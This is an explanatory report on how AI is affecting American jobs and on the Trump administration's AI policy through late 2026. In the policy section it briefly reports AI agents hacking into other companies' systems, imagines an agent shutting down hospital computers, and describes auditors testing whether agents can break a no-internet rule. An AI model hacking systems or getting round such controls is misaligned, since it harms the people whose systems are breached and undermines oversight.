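| Allowing for | Shortfall, in percentage points | Margin of error (95%) |
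|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | ±8 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ±10 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | ±11 |

Allowing for education halves the gap and leaves the estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as learning less during the pandemic. In that case, the lower figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university. If that makes occupations with many graduates more vulnerable to AI, allowing for education removes some of the effect the economists are trying to measure. They therefore treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found a gap in occupations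 where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, so graduates' troubles can't fully explain the results.

Researchers disagree more openly about the role of remote work. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that companies have become less willing to hire beginners because people who work from home are hard to train. Once they account for remote work, much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to payroll records and found that the link remained. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. Payroll records are probably more reliable for counting who has a job, but that alone doesn't settle which explanation is right.

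Writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2026, William Rodgers and Alice Kassens argued that a slow job market could produce a similar gap by itself. When companies do little hiring or firing, most workers keep their jobs but people looking for their first one struggle. Occupations exposed to AI often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze will hit that age group hardest in those occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that they see a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree. Their answer is fair, though the figures for the younger group are noisier.

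### Whether national data show the same gap

ADP's customers are larger than the average American employer and more likely to be manufacturers, so the economists looked for the same gap in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13.2 percentage points behind the least exposed in the ADP data but only 2.2 points behind in the survey, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

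The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ on schools, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in others. A graduate who would once have joined a consultancy may now be doing office work for a hospital. If so, AI or something else has moved young people between industries without reducing their employment nearly as much as the payroll data suggest. The Census Bureau's revised population estimates, which allow for more immigration, also explain part of the difference.

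*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a larger gap using a different national survey, the government's monthly household survey. It takes the change in young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, then subtracts the same figure for older workers. This gives a shortfall of about 12%, although the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed. A relative gap can open because other workers are doing better, so a shortfall of 12% or 19% doesn't mean that the same share of young workers lost their jobs.

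Lee Tucker, an economist at the Census Bureau, found a broadly similar pattern by age and industry in government records that cover most American employers. The records do not list occupations, so Tucker could measure exposure to AI only by industry.

### Other studies of hiring

Several researchers using other data have also found that young people are having more trouble getting into exposed jobs. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, estimate that employment of workers under 30 fell by about 8% in exposed occupations, without a rise in their unemployment. Fewer people entered those occupations from unemployment or from outside the labour force, and those already there were no more likely to leave. The unemployment rate can miss this change partly because someone who is never hired as a junior analyst is not counted as an unemployed analyst.

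In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, then doctoral students at Harvard, compared companies instead of occupations, using online résumés and job adverts covering about 285,000 American firms. They classed a firm as an adopter of AI if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at the adopters began to fall behind junior employment at other firms in 2023, mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors, while their senior employment kept growing.

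This design has the advantage of looking at companies that use AI rather than jobs in which they could use it. But companies choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm under pressure to save money might hire an AI specialist and stop hiring beginners without the first decision causing the second. Most companies that use AI never advertise for a specialist, so the comparison group includes many of them.

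Economists at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen noticeably among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They found that workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely to start a job in one of those occupations than before ChatGPT, but the result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic sells AI, but it is not obvious which result would suit the company, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs.

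The main evidence of actual layoffs is from California. Researchers at the California Policy Lab, a university research centre, studied claims for unemployment benefits and found what they call suggestive evidence that graduates in jobs exposed to AI were losing them more often. California has an unusual number of technology companies, so even a clear result there might not apply to the rest of the country.

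### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University asked whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Its researchers calculated what share of workers would have to switch occupations to restore an earlier mix. If clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers, nurses rose from 5% to 7%, and nothing else changed, the share would be 2%. The researchers compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the early years of office computers and the internet. Writing for Brookings, they described the result as broad stability.

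Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix of occupations is changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this began before generative AI was widely used. It found no link between AI exposure and changes in employment or unemployment. A June 2026 update reached much the same conclusion, according to a second-hand account, Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, tested five measures of exposure and also found no broad loss of employment in exposed jobs.

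These results fit the payroll study better than headlines suggest, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little change across all ages combined.

The most precise finding of no effect comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024 across 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programming, accounting and teaching. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. They ruled out an average effect on pay or hours larger than 1%. Users said that chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, which would give an employer little reason to cut jobs.

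The Danish data are stronger evidence about people who had jobs than about people who were looking for one. They also end in 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and could not yet do a day's work unaided. Danish employers may have reacted differently from American ones.

Executives reported much the same. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by a team that includes economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said that AI had had no effect on their company's employment over the previous three years. The explanations in Challenger's count come from the same sort of people, but executives have less reason to try to impress investors in a confidential survey.

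### Whether AI was "not killing" jobs

Hardly any of these researchers think AI has put a large share of workers out of a job, but most of those with detailed data on young people find weaker hiring in occupations exposed to AI, especially in professional services, information and finance. They disagree about how large the gap is nationally, when it began and how much of it AI caused. Published estimates for young workers run from almost nothing to about a fifth. AI probably caused some of the gap, because the gap has kept widening as the models have improved and is largest where people use AI to do whole tasks. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern. However, allowing for education has a large effect on the estimates, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to AI.

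Trump was right in February 2026 if he meant that AI was not causing mass job losses, and the Danish and Yale studies already supported him. He was almost certainly wrong if he meant that no one was losing a job to AI. Employers had blamed AI for 54,836 job cuts in the previous year, and all of them would have to be mistaken or dishonest for the true number to be zero. The payroll study, also public by then, had estimated a 16% decline for the most exposed young workers.

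Trump's answer to Llamas is harder to defend in December. In the first 11 months of 2026, employers blamed AI for more than two and a half times as many job cuts as in all of 2025, and the shortfall for young workers has grown to 19%. AI has still not caused mass unemployment, but the evidence fits that answer less well than Trump's reply in May, that people who feared for their jobs were "probably right, maybe a little bit". Even that may understate the risk for young people looking for a first job in an exposed occupation.

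## Whether AI will create more jobs than it removes

Trump's main argument about the future of jobs was that people had wrongly feared the internet and robots would destroy work, so they are probably wrong about AI too. He also made the stronger prediction that AI would be the "greatest jobs producer".

Trump could easily be right if he meant that AI will create a very large number of new jobs, not counting the ones it removes. A very large net gain is much less likely, because the country would run out of workers. Only about 6.9 million Americans are unemployed, and the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work is already close to its record. Over several decades, the number of jobs depends mostly on how many people want one. It is harder to say whether people who lose work to AI will find other work, and what it will pay.

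### How automation can add or remove jobs

The standard way to think about this comes from Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale. Their model uses the same list of tasks as Acemoglu's estimate of AI's economic effect, and assumes that companies give each task to whichever is cheaper, a person or a machine. When a new machine arrives, the number of jobs changes by roughly

*P* + *N* − *D*

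Here *D* is displacement, the work that machines take over. *P* is the extra human work that companies need because lower costs let them cut prices and sell more. *N* is the work in new tasks that people do better than machines.

Suppose 1,000 people make promotional videos for small businesses and another 1,000 prepare tax returns. AI takes over 30% of the work in both industries, and prices fall by 20%. Each industry also needs 60 people for new tasks, such as checking what the AI produces. Many shops that couldn't afford a video before now buy one, so video sales rise by 50%. Hardly anyone needs a second tax return, so tax return sales rise by only 10%.

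| | Videos | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Displacement (*D*) | −300 | −300 |
| Extra work from higher sales (*P*) | +350 | +70 |
| New tasks (*N*) | +60 | +60 |
| Jobs at the end | 1,110 | 830 |

The technology is equally good in both industries, but employment rises in one and falls in the other because customers respond differently to lower prices. People who pay less for tax preparation will spend the savings on something else, which creates jobs elsewhere, though those jobs may be in another town or need different skills.

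Machines that are only slightly better than the people they replace are the worst for workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes this as "so-so automation". Supermarket self-checkout tills may be an example. They displace cashiers but save so little money that prices barely fall, so *P* is close to zero.

### Robots in the United States and Germany

Robots did eliminate jobs in the United States, contrary to what Trump suggested. American companies roughly quadrupled their stock of industrial robots between 1993 and 2007, to about one for every thousand workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets, whose industries had adopted robots to very different degrees. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

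Each robot a company installs removes about six local jobs but only 3.3 nationwide, because other areas benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits, according to Brown's article for MIT's Sloan business school, *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*. The total loss came to about 400,000 jobs, or about one in 400 of today's American jobs, too few to notice in the national totals. The national figure of 3.3 is less certain than the local one, because comparing places can't directly measure gains that spread across the whole country.

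Germany installed many more robots per worker than the United States and lost no jobs overall. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied a similar method to German social security records from 1994 to 2014. They found that robots reduced factory employment by only about half as much as in the United States. New service jobs, especially in services that local businesses buy from one another, made up for the whole loss.

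The displacement in Germany mostly affected young people. Factories kept their existing workers and moved many to new tasks, often better paid, but hired fewer beginners, so more young people started their careers in services. American employers seem to be treating young people in jobs exposed to AI similarly. The displacement may not have hurt young Germans in the long run, because more of them went to university.

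Average earnings among German factory workers hardly changed, but workers who stayed at their plants gained, while those who had to leave usually took a pay cut and did not easily recover. Factory job losses were also concentrated in areas with weak unions. The evidence on robots therefore supports a narrower claim than Trump's, that new work can replace the old if other industries are hiring and employers retrain their existing workers.

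### Jobs that the internet removed and created

The internet is a better precedent for Trump's claim. American payrolls grew from about 117 million jobs in 1995, when the internet opened to business, to about 151 million in 2019, although population growth explains much of the increase.

Some occupations and industries shrank sharply. The United States had about 135,000 travel agents in 2000 and fewer than 70,000 in 2022. Newspaper publishers employed about 458,000 people in 1990 and 183,000 in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same period, employment in internet publishing and web search rose from about 30,000 to 198,000, which made up for only about three-fifths of the newspapers' losses.

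The larger gains came in software and warehousing. The number of software developers rose from about 700,000 in 2000 to about 1.7 million in 2023, though changes in how the government classifies programmers account for some of that increase. Warehouse employment grew from around 500,000 to about 1.8 million over the same period, largely because of online shopping. Few of the people who worried about the internet in 1995 would have predicted a boom in warehouse work.

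Estimates of the internet's net effect on jobs are rough. In 2011 the consultancy McKinsey calculated that the internet had destroyed 500,000 jobs in France over 15 years and created 1.2 million. McKinsey could count jobs with an obvious link to the internet, but it could not measure what the same people would have done without it. Still, the evidence broadly supports Trump's view that the internet did not reduce total employment, though few travel agents could simply become software developers.

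### Work that did not exist in 1940

Autor, Chin and colleagues report in *New Frontiers* (2022) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They identified the new titles by comparing editions of the index that the Census Bureau uses to classify jobs. Some of these titles describe narrower versions of old jobs, but many, such as those in software and modern medicine, describe new kinds of work.

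This is the best evidence that new tasks keep appearing, but they appear slowly. If the share of jobs with old titles fell at a steady rate over those 78 years, new work replaced about 1.2% of jobs a year, or a little under 2 million a year in today's workforce. AI could displace people faster than that without reducing total employment, but only if new work also arrived faster than it has before or existing kinds of work expanded.

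Only some inventions create new work. The economists compared the text of patents with descriptions of workers' tasks and products. A patent that resembles a worker's tasks probably describes a machine that could replace the worker. One that resembles the worker's product probably describes a way to make that product better or more varied, as a new medical scanner does for a radiographer, and only patents of this second kind led to new job titles.

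Autor and colleagues also found that automation has reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than in the previous four decades, while the increase in demand from inventions that help workers has not grown. They tentatively conclude that automation "may be pulling ahead". Before 1980, much new work was in factories and offices at middling pay, but since then it has mostly been well-paid professional work or poorly paid service work. This history is good evidence for Trump's expectation that new jobs will appear, but weaker evidence that they will suit the people who lose the old ones.

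### If AI can also do the new tasks

In all these precedents, machines could do some things and not others. Web pages created work for web designers because computers could not design web pages. If AI can do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it, *N* goes to machines as well. So does much of *P*, because a company that sells more can meet the extra demand with more AI.

In a talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He says it did so in the past because the economy could not grow without more human work. In slides published by the Bank of England, he expects mental work to lose relative value first, and physical work to follow once robots can build more robots.

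In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave more specific reasons for doubting the precedents. He argued that AI is improving faster than people can retrain, and at many kinds of mental work at once, so an analyst who moves into a similar field may find AI there too. He also argued that when a model is bad at part of a job, its developers can often fix the weakness in the next version, which leaves people less time to specialise in what AI can't do.

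In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI will be able to do all useful work, but still concludes that people may keep their jobs. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests hospitality and the arts as examples of supplementary work. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because the economy needs ever more of it. People may keep some supplementary work because the computing power needed to do it is worth more elsewhere.

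Pay is the problem in this economy. If the compute needed to replace a bookkeeper for an hour costs $30, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $30 an hour. Wages stay above zero, and in Restrepo's model they are on average higher than before, but they stop rising with the economy. The largest share of income that can go to workers is

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *H* is the compute needed to replicate all human work and *Q* is the compute the economy has. When the two are equal, workers receive at most half of all income. When the economy has 99 times as much compute as it would need to replicate everyone, they receive at most 1%. A president could truthfully announce record employment in that economy while nearly all income went to the owners of computers.

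Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo thinks most human work won't be automated, but he claims only that much of today's work "may never be automated". His model describes a distant future in which markets work perfectly, so it doesn't estimate how many people would be out of work before then. Restrepo advises Anthropic on economics, though his conclusion does little to promote AI.

David Autor, the MIT economist who led the work on new job titles, thinks AI could help many workers by letting people with less training do jobs that now need an expert. A nurse with a good diagnostic system, for example, could take on some of a doctor's work. But Autor and Neil Thompson have shown that the effect depends on which tasks machines take. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that automating the easy parts of an occupation raises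 the skill and pay of the job that remains, while automating the expert parts lowers both. The number of jobs can fall in the first case and rise in the second, because fewer people can do a more expert job and more people can do an easier one.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a similar split over job creation. Optimists expect AI to make society so much richer that people will pay for more work by other humans. Pessimists think AI will take over some jobs entirely, and that companies built around AI will force their competitors to lay people off.

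The historical argument should hold as long as people can do plenty of useful work better or more cheaply than machines. In 2026 they still can, especially in work that requires hands or the trust of another person. But AI has begun to do original research in mathematics, which the internet and welding robots could not do, so past technologies are a poor guide to what will happen to office work over the next 20 years.

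### Jobs at the plants that companies had yet to build

Most of the hiring Trump seemed to expect at the "major plants" would be temporary, because a data centre needs many workers during construction but few once it is running.

| Site | Construction workers at the peak | Permanent jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical large data centre in Virginia (state auditors, 2024) | About 1,500 | About 50 |
| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (early 2025 plan) | About 1,500 | About 100 |
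| Microsoft's site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (2025 plan) | More than 3,000 | About 500 |
| Meta's site in Richland Parish, Louisiana (2024 plan) | About 5,000 | 500 or more |

The companies supplied the figures for the last two sites, and they have an interest in promising jobs to places that give them tax breaks. Even so, each site needs about six to 30 builders for every permanent employee. The builders can move to the next site, but their jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new sites.

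Running data centres can't make AI the greatest producer of jobs. Meta planned about 2 gigawatts of capacity for its Louisiana site. At 500 permanent jobs per site, a million jobs would take 2,000 sites of that size, which would need about eight times as much electricity as the United States generates.

Trump's claim in September that AI had already created "millions and millions" of construction jobs is implausible, because the entire American construction industry employs only about 8.3 million people. Furman's estimate that the data centre boom has lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points implies a net gain of around 170,000 jobs of all kinds, not counting the effect of higher share prices. More than 170,000 people work on the sites, but many would otherwise be building something else.

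In a study for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, the accountancy firm PwC estimated that American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023. Only about 600,000 of those jobs were in the industry itself. The rest were at its suppliers, or at shops and other businesses where workers from the industry and its suppliers spent their wages. Most of those jobs existed long before the AI boom, and many of the people in them would have found other work without data centres.

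If Trump's forecast comes true, the jobs will therefore have to come from businesses that use AI, not from the buildings that house it.

### Forecasts of jobs gained and lost

In the best-known pessimistic forecast, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. His January 2026 essay repeated the warning about entry-level jobs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the forecast has not come true on its shortest timeline, though the five-year period runs until 2030.

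The most quoted hopeful forecast is from the World Economic Forum, which surveyed more than 1,000 large employers around the world for a January 2025 report. It predicted that 170 million new jobs would appear by 2030 and 92 million would disappear, a net gain of 78 million. Those totals include the effects of population growth, the move to clean energy and other changes. The Forum expected AI and related information technology to create 11 million jobs and eliminate 9 million, accounting for only about 2 million of the net gain.

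In August 2025, economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of American workers if companies adopted it widely, and to raise unemployment by about half a percentage point while those workers found other jobs. Economists who answered a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute also made fairly mild central forecasts. But if AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to about 55% by 2050.

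AI experts and the public also disagree. In a Pew survey that Tech Times UK cites, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts.

In September 2026, Anthropic's institute published three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues for the American economy in 2030. The researchers stress that these are not predictions and assign them no probabilities. In their model, AI affects "cognitive" occupations, including management, professional, sales and office jobs, but not jobs such as construction.

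| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | Unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | Cognitive employment falls by 4% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other occupations is 34% higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Their median answers led to results close to those of the substantial scenario.

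The three scenarios barely differ until after 2027, so the mild job losses so far fit any of them, and good employment figures in 2026 are little help in predicting employment in 2030.

None of this can confirm that AI will be the greatest jobs producer. Korinek and colleagues fix the supply of workers in advance, so AI can move people between occupations or put them out of work but can do little to raise total employment. They also choose how many new tasks appear for each task that AI takes over, which is what Trump and his critics disagree about. Some of their assumptions are too optimistic. In the model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and unemployed people don't weaken the economy by spending less.

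A reasonable forecast for 2030 is that AI will have displaced several million American workers, most of whom will have found other work, and that total employment will be close to what it would have been without AI. A much worse outcome is plausible if AI agents become able to do whole office jobs in the next two or three years. A large net gain in jobs is the least likely outcome, because unemployment is already so low.

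### What "if you're smart" would require

Trump said that people do great in the end "if you're smart". In Germany, the workers who benefited from robots were those whose employers kept them on, and being smart may have had little to do with it. In Pennsylvania, experienced workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s were still earning about 25% less several years later, according to a well-known study.

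Retraining could help some of them. Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist, and his colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that train people for a particular industry with the help of its employers. The best programmes raised earnings by more than a tenth. But they screened applicants first, so they might do less for the average person. Researchers who tested the main federal training programme in the 2010s found little sign that paying for training raised earnings.

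Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in the Straits Times report *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) that the Trump administration has cut federal programmes that give workers new skills. These cuts make it harder for workers to meet Trump's condition of being smart about AI, because they have fewer places to learn how.

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* proposes modernising and expanding active labour market policies, such as training and help finding work. It cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, when companies are cutting costs anyway. A programme sized for a normal year could therefore be far too small in a recession. Programmes for laid-off workers would also miss many of the people AI seems to be hurting now, who are young and were never hired.

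Other proposals made in 2026 would share the income from AI instead of helping people compete with it. In June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies' stock. He argues that AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, so everyone should benefit from the wealth it produces. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and data centres. Garekar reported that Trump was preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies with their leaders. Unions have asked for guarantees that employers won't use AI to lay people off or cut their pay.

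Which of these policies would help most depends on how closely AI resembles earlier machines. If people remain better than AI at many new tasks, training and job-search help are more useful, and a large tax on AI companies could slow the growth that creates those tasks. If the distant future Restrepo describes arrives, workers would receive a shrinking share of national income even if they retrained perfectly, and most people would need to own part of the machines or receive some of the income the machines generate.

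## Presidential responsibility and rules for AI companies

Llamas asked Trump whether it would be "on you" if AI affected humanity negatively. In the same question, he mentioned that some heads of AI companies wanted guardrails and asked whether Trump worried that the technology could get out of control. Trump twice replied, "Everything's on me," according to Senate Democrats. He accepted responsibility but didn't say what it would require of him. By December his administration had set up a voluntary review of new models and a voluntary accord with six companies. Neither allows the government to stop a company from releasing a model.

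### Causing harm, being liable for it and answering to voters

If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers and patients died, a president who said the deaths were "on me" could mean that he had caused them, was legally responsible for them, or had to answer to voters for them.

If Trump had repealed a testing rule that would have exposed the fault, he could be part of the cause of the patients' deaths, because they might have lived if he had kept the rule. But the developer would also be part of the cause, and anyone blaming Trump would have to show that the test would have caught the fault. Similarly, Trump could claim some credit for a drug discovered with AI only if his policies had made the discovery more likely.

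Trump would face almost no legal liability. The Supreme Court held in *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) that nobody can sue a president for damages over official acts, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) it gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for such acts. Signing or repealing an order on AI is plainly an official act. The patients' families would have to sue the developer or the business that used the agent.

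A president's responsibility for AI is mainly political. The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president a third time, so voters can punish only his party, by voting against its other candidates. Congress could impeach him, but removing him would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

On 29 September a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking. "It's not AI, it's SI," he answered, and explained the government's new name for the technology, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The question is difficult because the main federal hacking law generally requires intent to break in. Prosecutors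 can't charge a program, and its developer may not have intended a break-in. A victim could more easily bring a civil suit, where carelessness can be enough.

### Trump's AI policy by February 2026

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. He also told federal agencies to prevent discrimination by AI systems. In the order, published on GovInfo, he promised "robust technical evaluations" and "careful oversight". Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, to remove what he saw as obstacles to American companies. The repeal ended the duty to report. Biden's order had never given the government the power to block dangerous models.

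Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. It gave federal agencies more than 100 instructions, and Trump signed three orders alongside it, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). One required agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, another sped up approval of data centres, and the third promoted exports of American AI. The plan mainly aimed for faster development with less regulation, but it also supported open-weight models and better ways of testing AI, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. White House officials expected agencies to take six to twelve months to carry it out, so much of it was still new when Trump spoke to Llamas.

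Trump's December 2025 order targeted the states, some of which had begun to write their own AI rules. California, for example, had passed a law requiring developers of frontier models to publish plans for avoiding catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Trump wanted a single, light national standard instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome.

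A president cannot repeal a state law. A court can strike one down and Congress can override one, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ban on state AI regulation. The order's immediate effect was therefore to discourage states from passing new laws. When Llamas brought up guardrails, the federal government required less of frontier developers than it had under Biden and was trying to stop the states from requiring more.

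### The June order and the bills in Congress

In March 2026 the administration published a framework for a federal law that would override many state laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do* points out that a company can show it met each requirement when the rules are detailed. Under a general federal standard with no technical specifications, it would instead need evidence of what its system did, who authorised it and whether its controls were working, without knowing in advance exactly what a court would ask for.

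Anthropic then restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and the White House began arguing over how closely to check new models. In May, the White House scrapped a draft order that would have made companies submit models for testing 90 days before release. On 2 June, Trump signed a weaker version without a ceremony, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. It asks companies to submit frontier models 30 days before release and sets up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information about software flaws. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) describes the order's goals as promoting innovation, reducing burdensome regulation and protecting computer systems from attack.

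Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, and that the Democratic senator Mark Warner partly welcomed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order disclaims any power to license models or approve their release. But it also warns that companies could come to feel obliged to take part in the voluntary reviews and join a special tier of "trusted partners". A company that refused might lose government customers, for instance.

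Trump told Caputo in June that the government would find the bad in AI and stop it. The order helps officials find it, but if they discovered during the 30 days that a model could plan an attack on the power grid, nothing in the order would prevent the company from releasing the model. Trump was also preparing to discuss government stakes in AI companies. Shares with enough votes would give the government influence over the companies, but also a financial reason to want them to grow quickly.

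Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would create a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). It would also override state laws.

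No such federal standard existed by early December. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare on 7 December, still describes American AI law as a patchwork and treats a federal standard as a possibility for the next Congress.

### The argument over slowing down

Calls to slow AI development grew louder in September. At a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, NPR). Soon afterwards he posted that the warnings of doomsday were a hoax.

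A hoax is a deliberate deception, and that charge is hard to sustain against people whose warnings cost them money. Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of a slowdown, runs a company that sells AI. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that "pacing our progress" sometimes meant not training a model at all. A company gains little from delaying its own product over a danger it doesn't believe in, although AI companies can benefit from frightening talk, which makes their products sound powerful and may bring rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. These decisions are good evidence that the fears are sincere, but much weaker evidence that the worst predictions are correct.

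### The accord of 29 September

Trump had lunch with technology executives at the White House on 29 September, then took questions on the driveway for about half an hour with the executives standing behind him. That evening he posted an accord he had signed with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. The list of signatories comes from an Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The list does not include Amazon or Microsoft, which also build AI models and run many of the country's data centres.

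The companies agreed to create "robust internal controls" and to hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board is to read the internal and external auditors' reports. The companies also promised to work to keep their AI tools from hacking or otherwise getting into computer systems in unintended ways.

Large American companies check their accounts in roughly this way. At an AI company, one control might be a rule that no agent under test can reach the public internet. The company's internal team would try to break the rule and record what happened. The external auditor would examine those records, perhaps repeat some of the tests, and report any failures to the board committee, whose members are supposed to be independent of the managers who want to release the model quickly.

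The accord differs from financial auditing in how it is enforced. Federal law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, a public body inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The AI accord has no penalties. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." He also compared it to a constitution and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies could embarrass a signatory that broke its commitments, but they are competitors and the accord gives them no power to inspect one another.

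Trump had talked of a board of about ten people to watch over AI. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with three vice chairs. It has no authority in statute, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, points out. The force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

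| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

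The dates make the accord easier to judge, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will also set their own "internal" minimum standards, so an auditor can confirm that a company fully complies with a weak standard.

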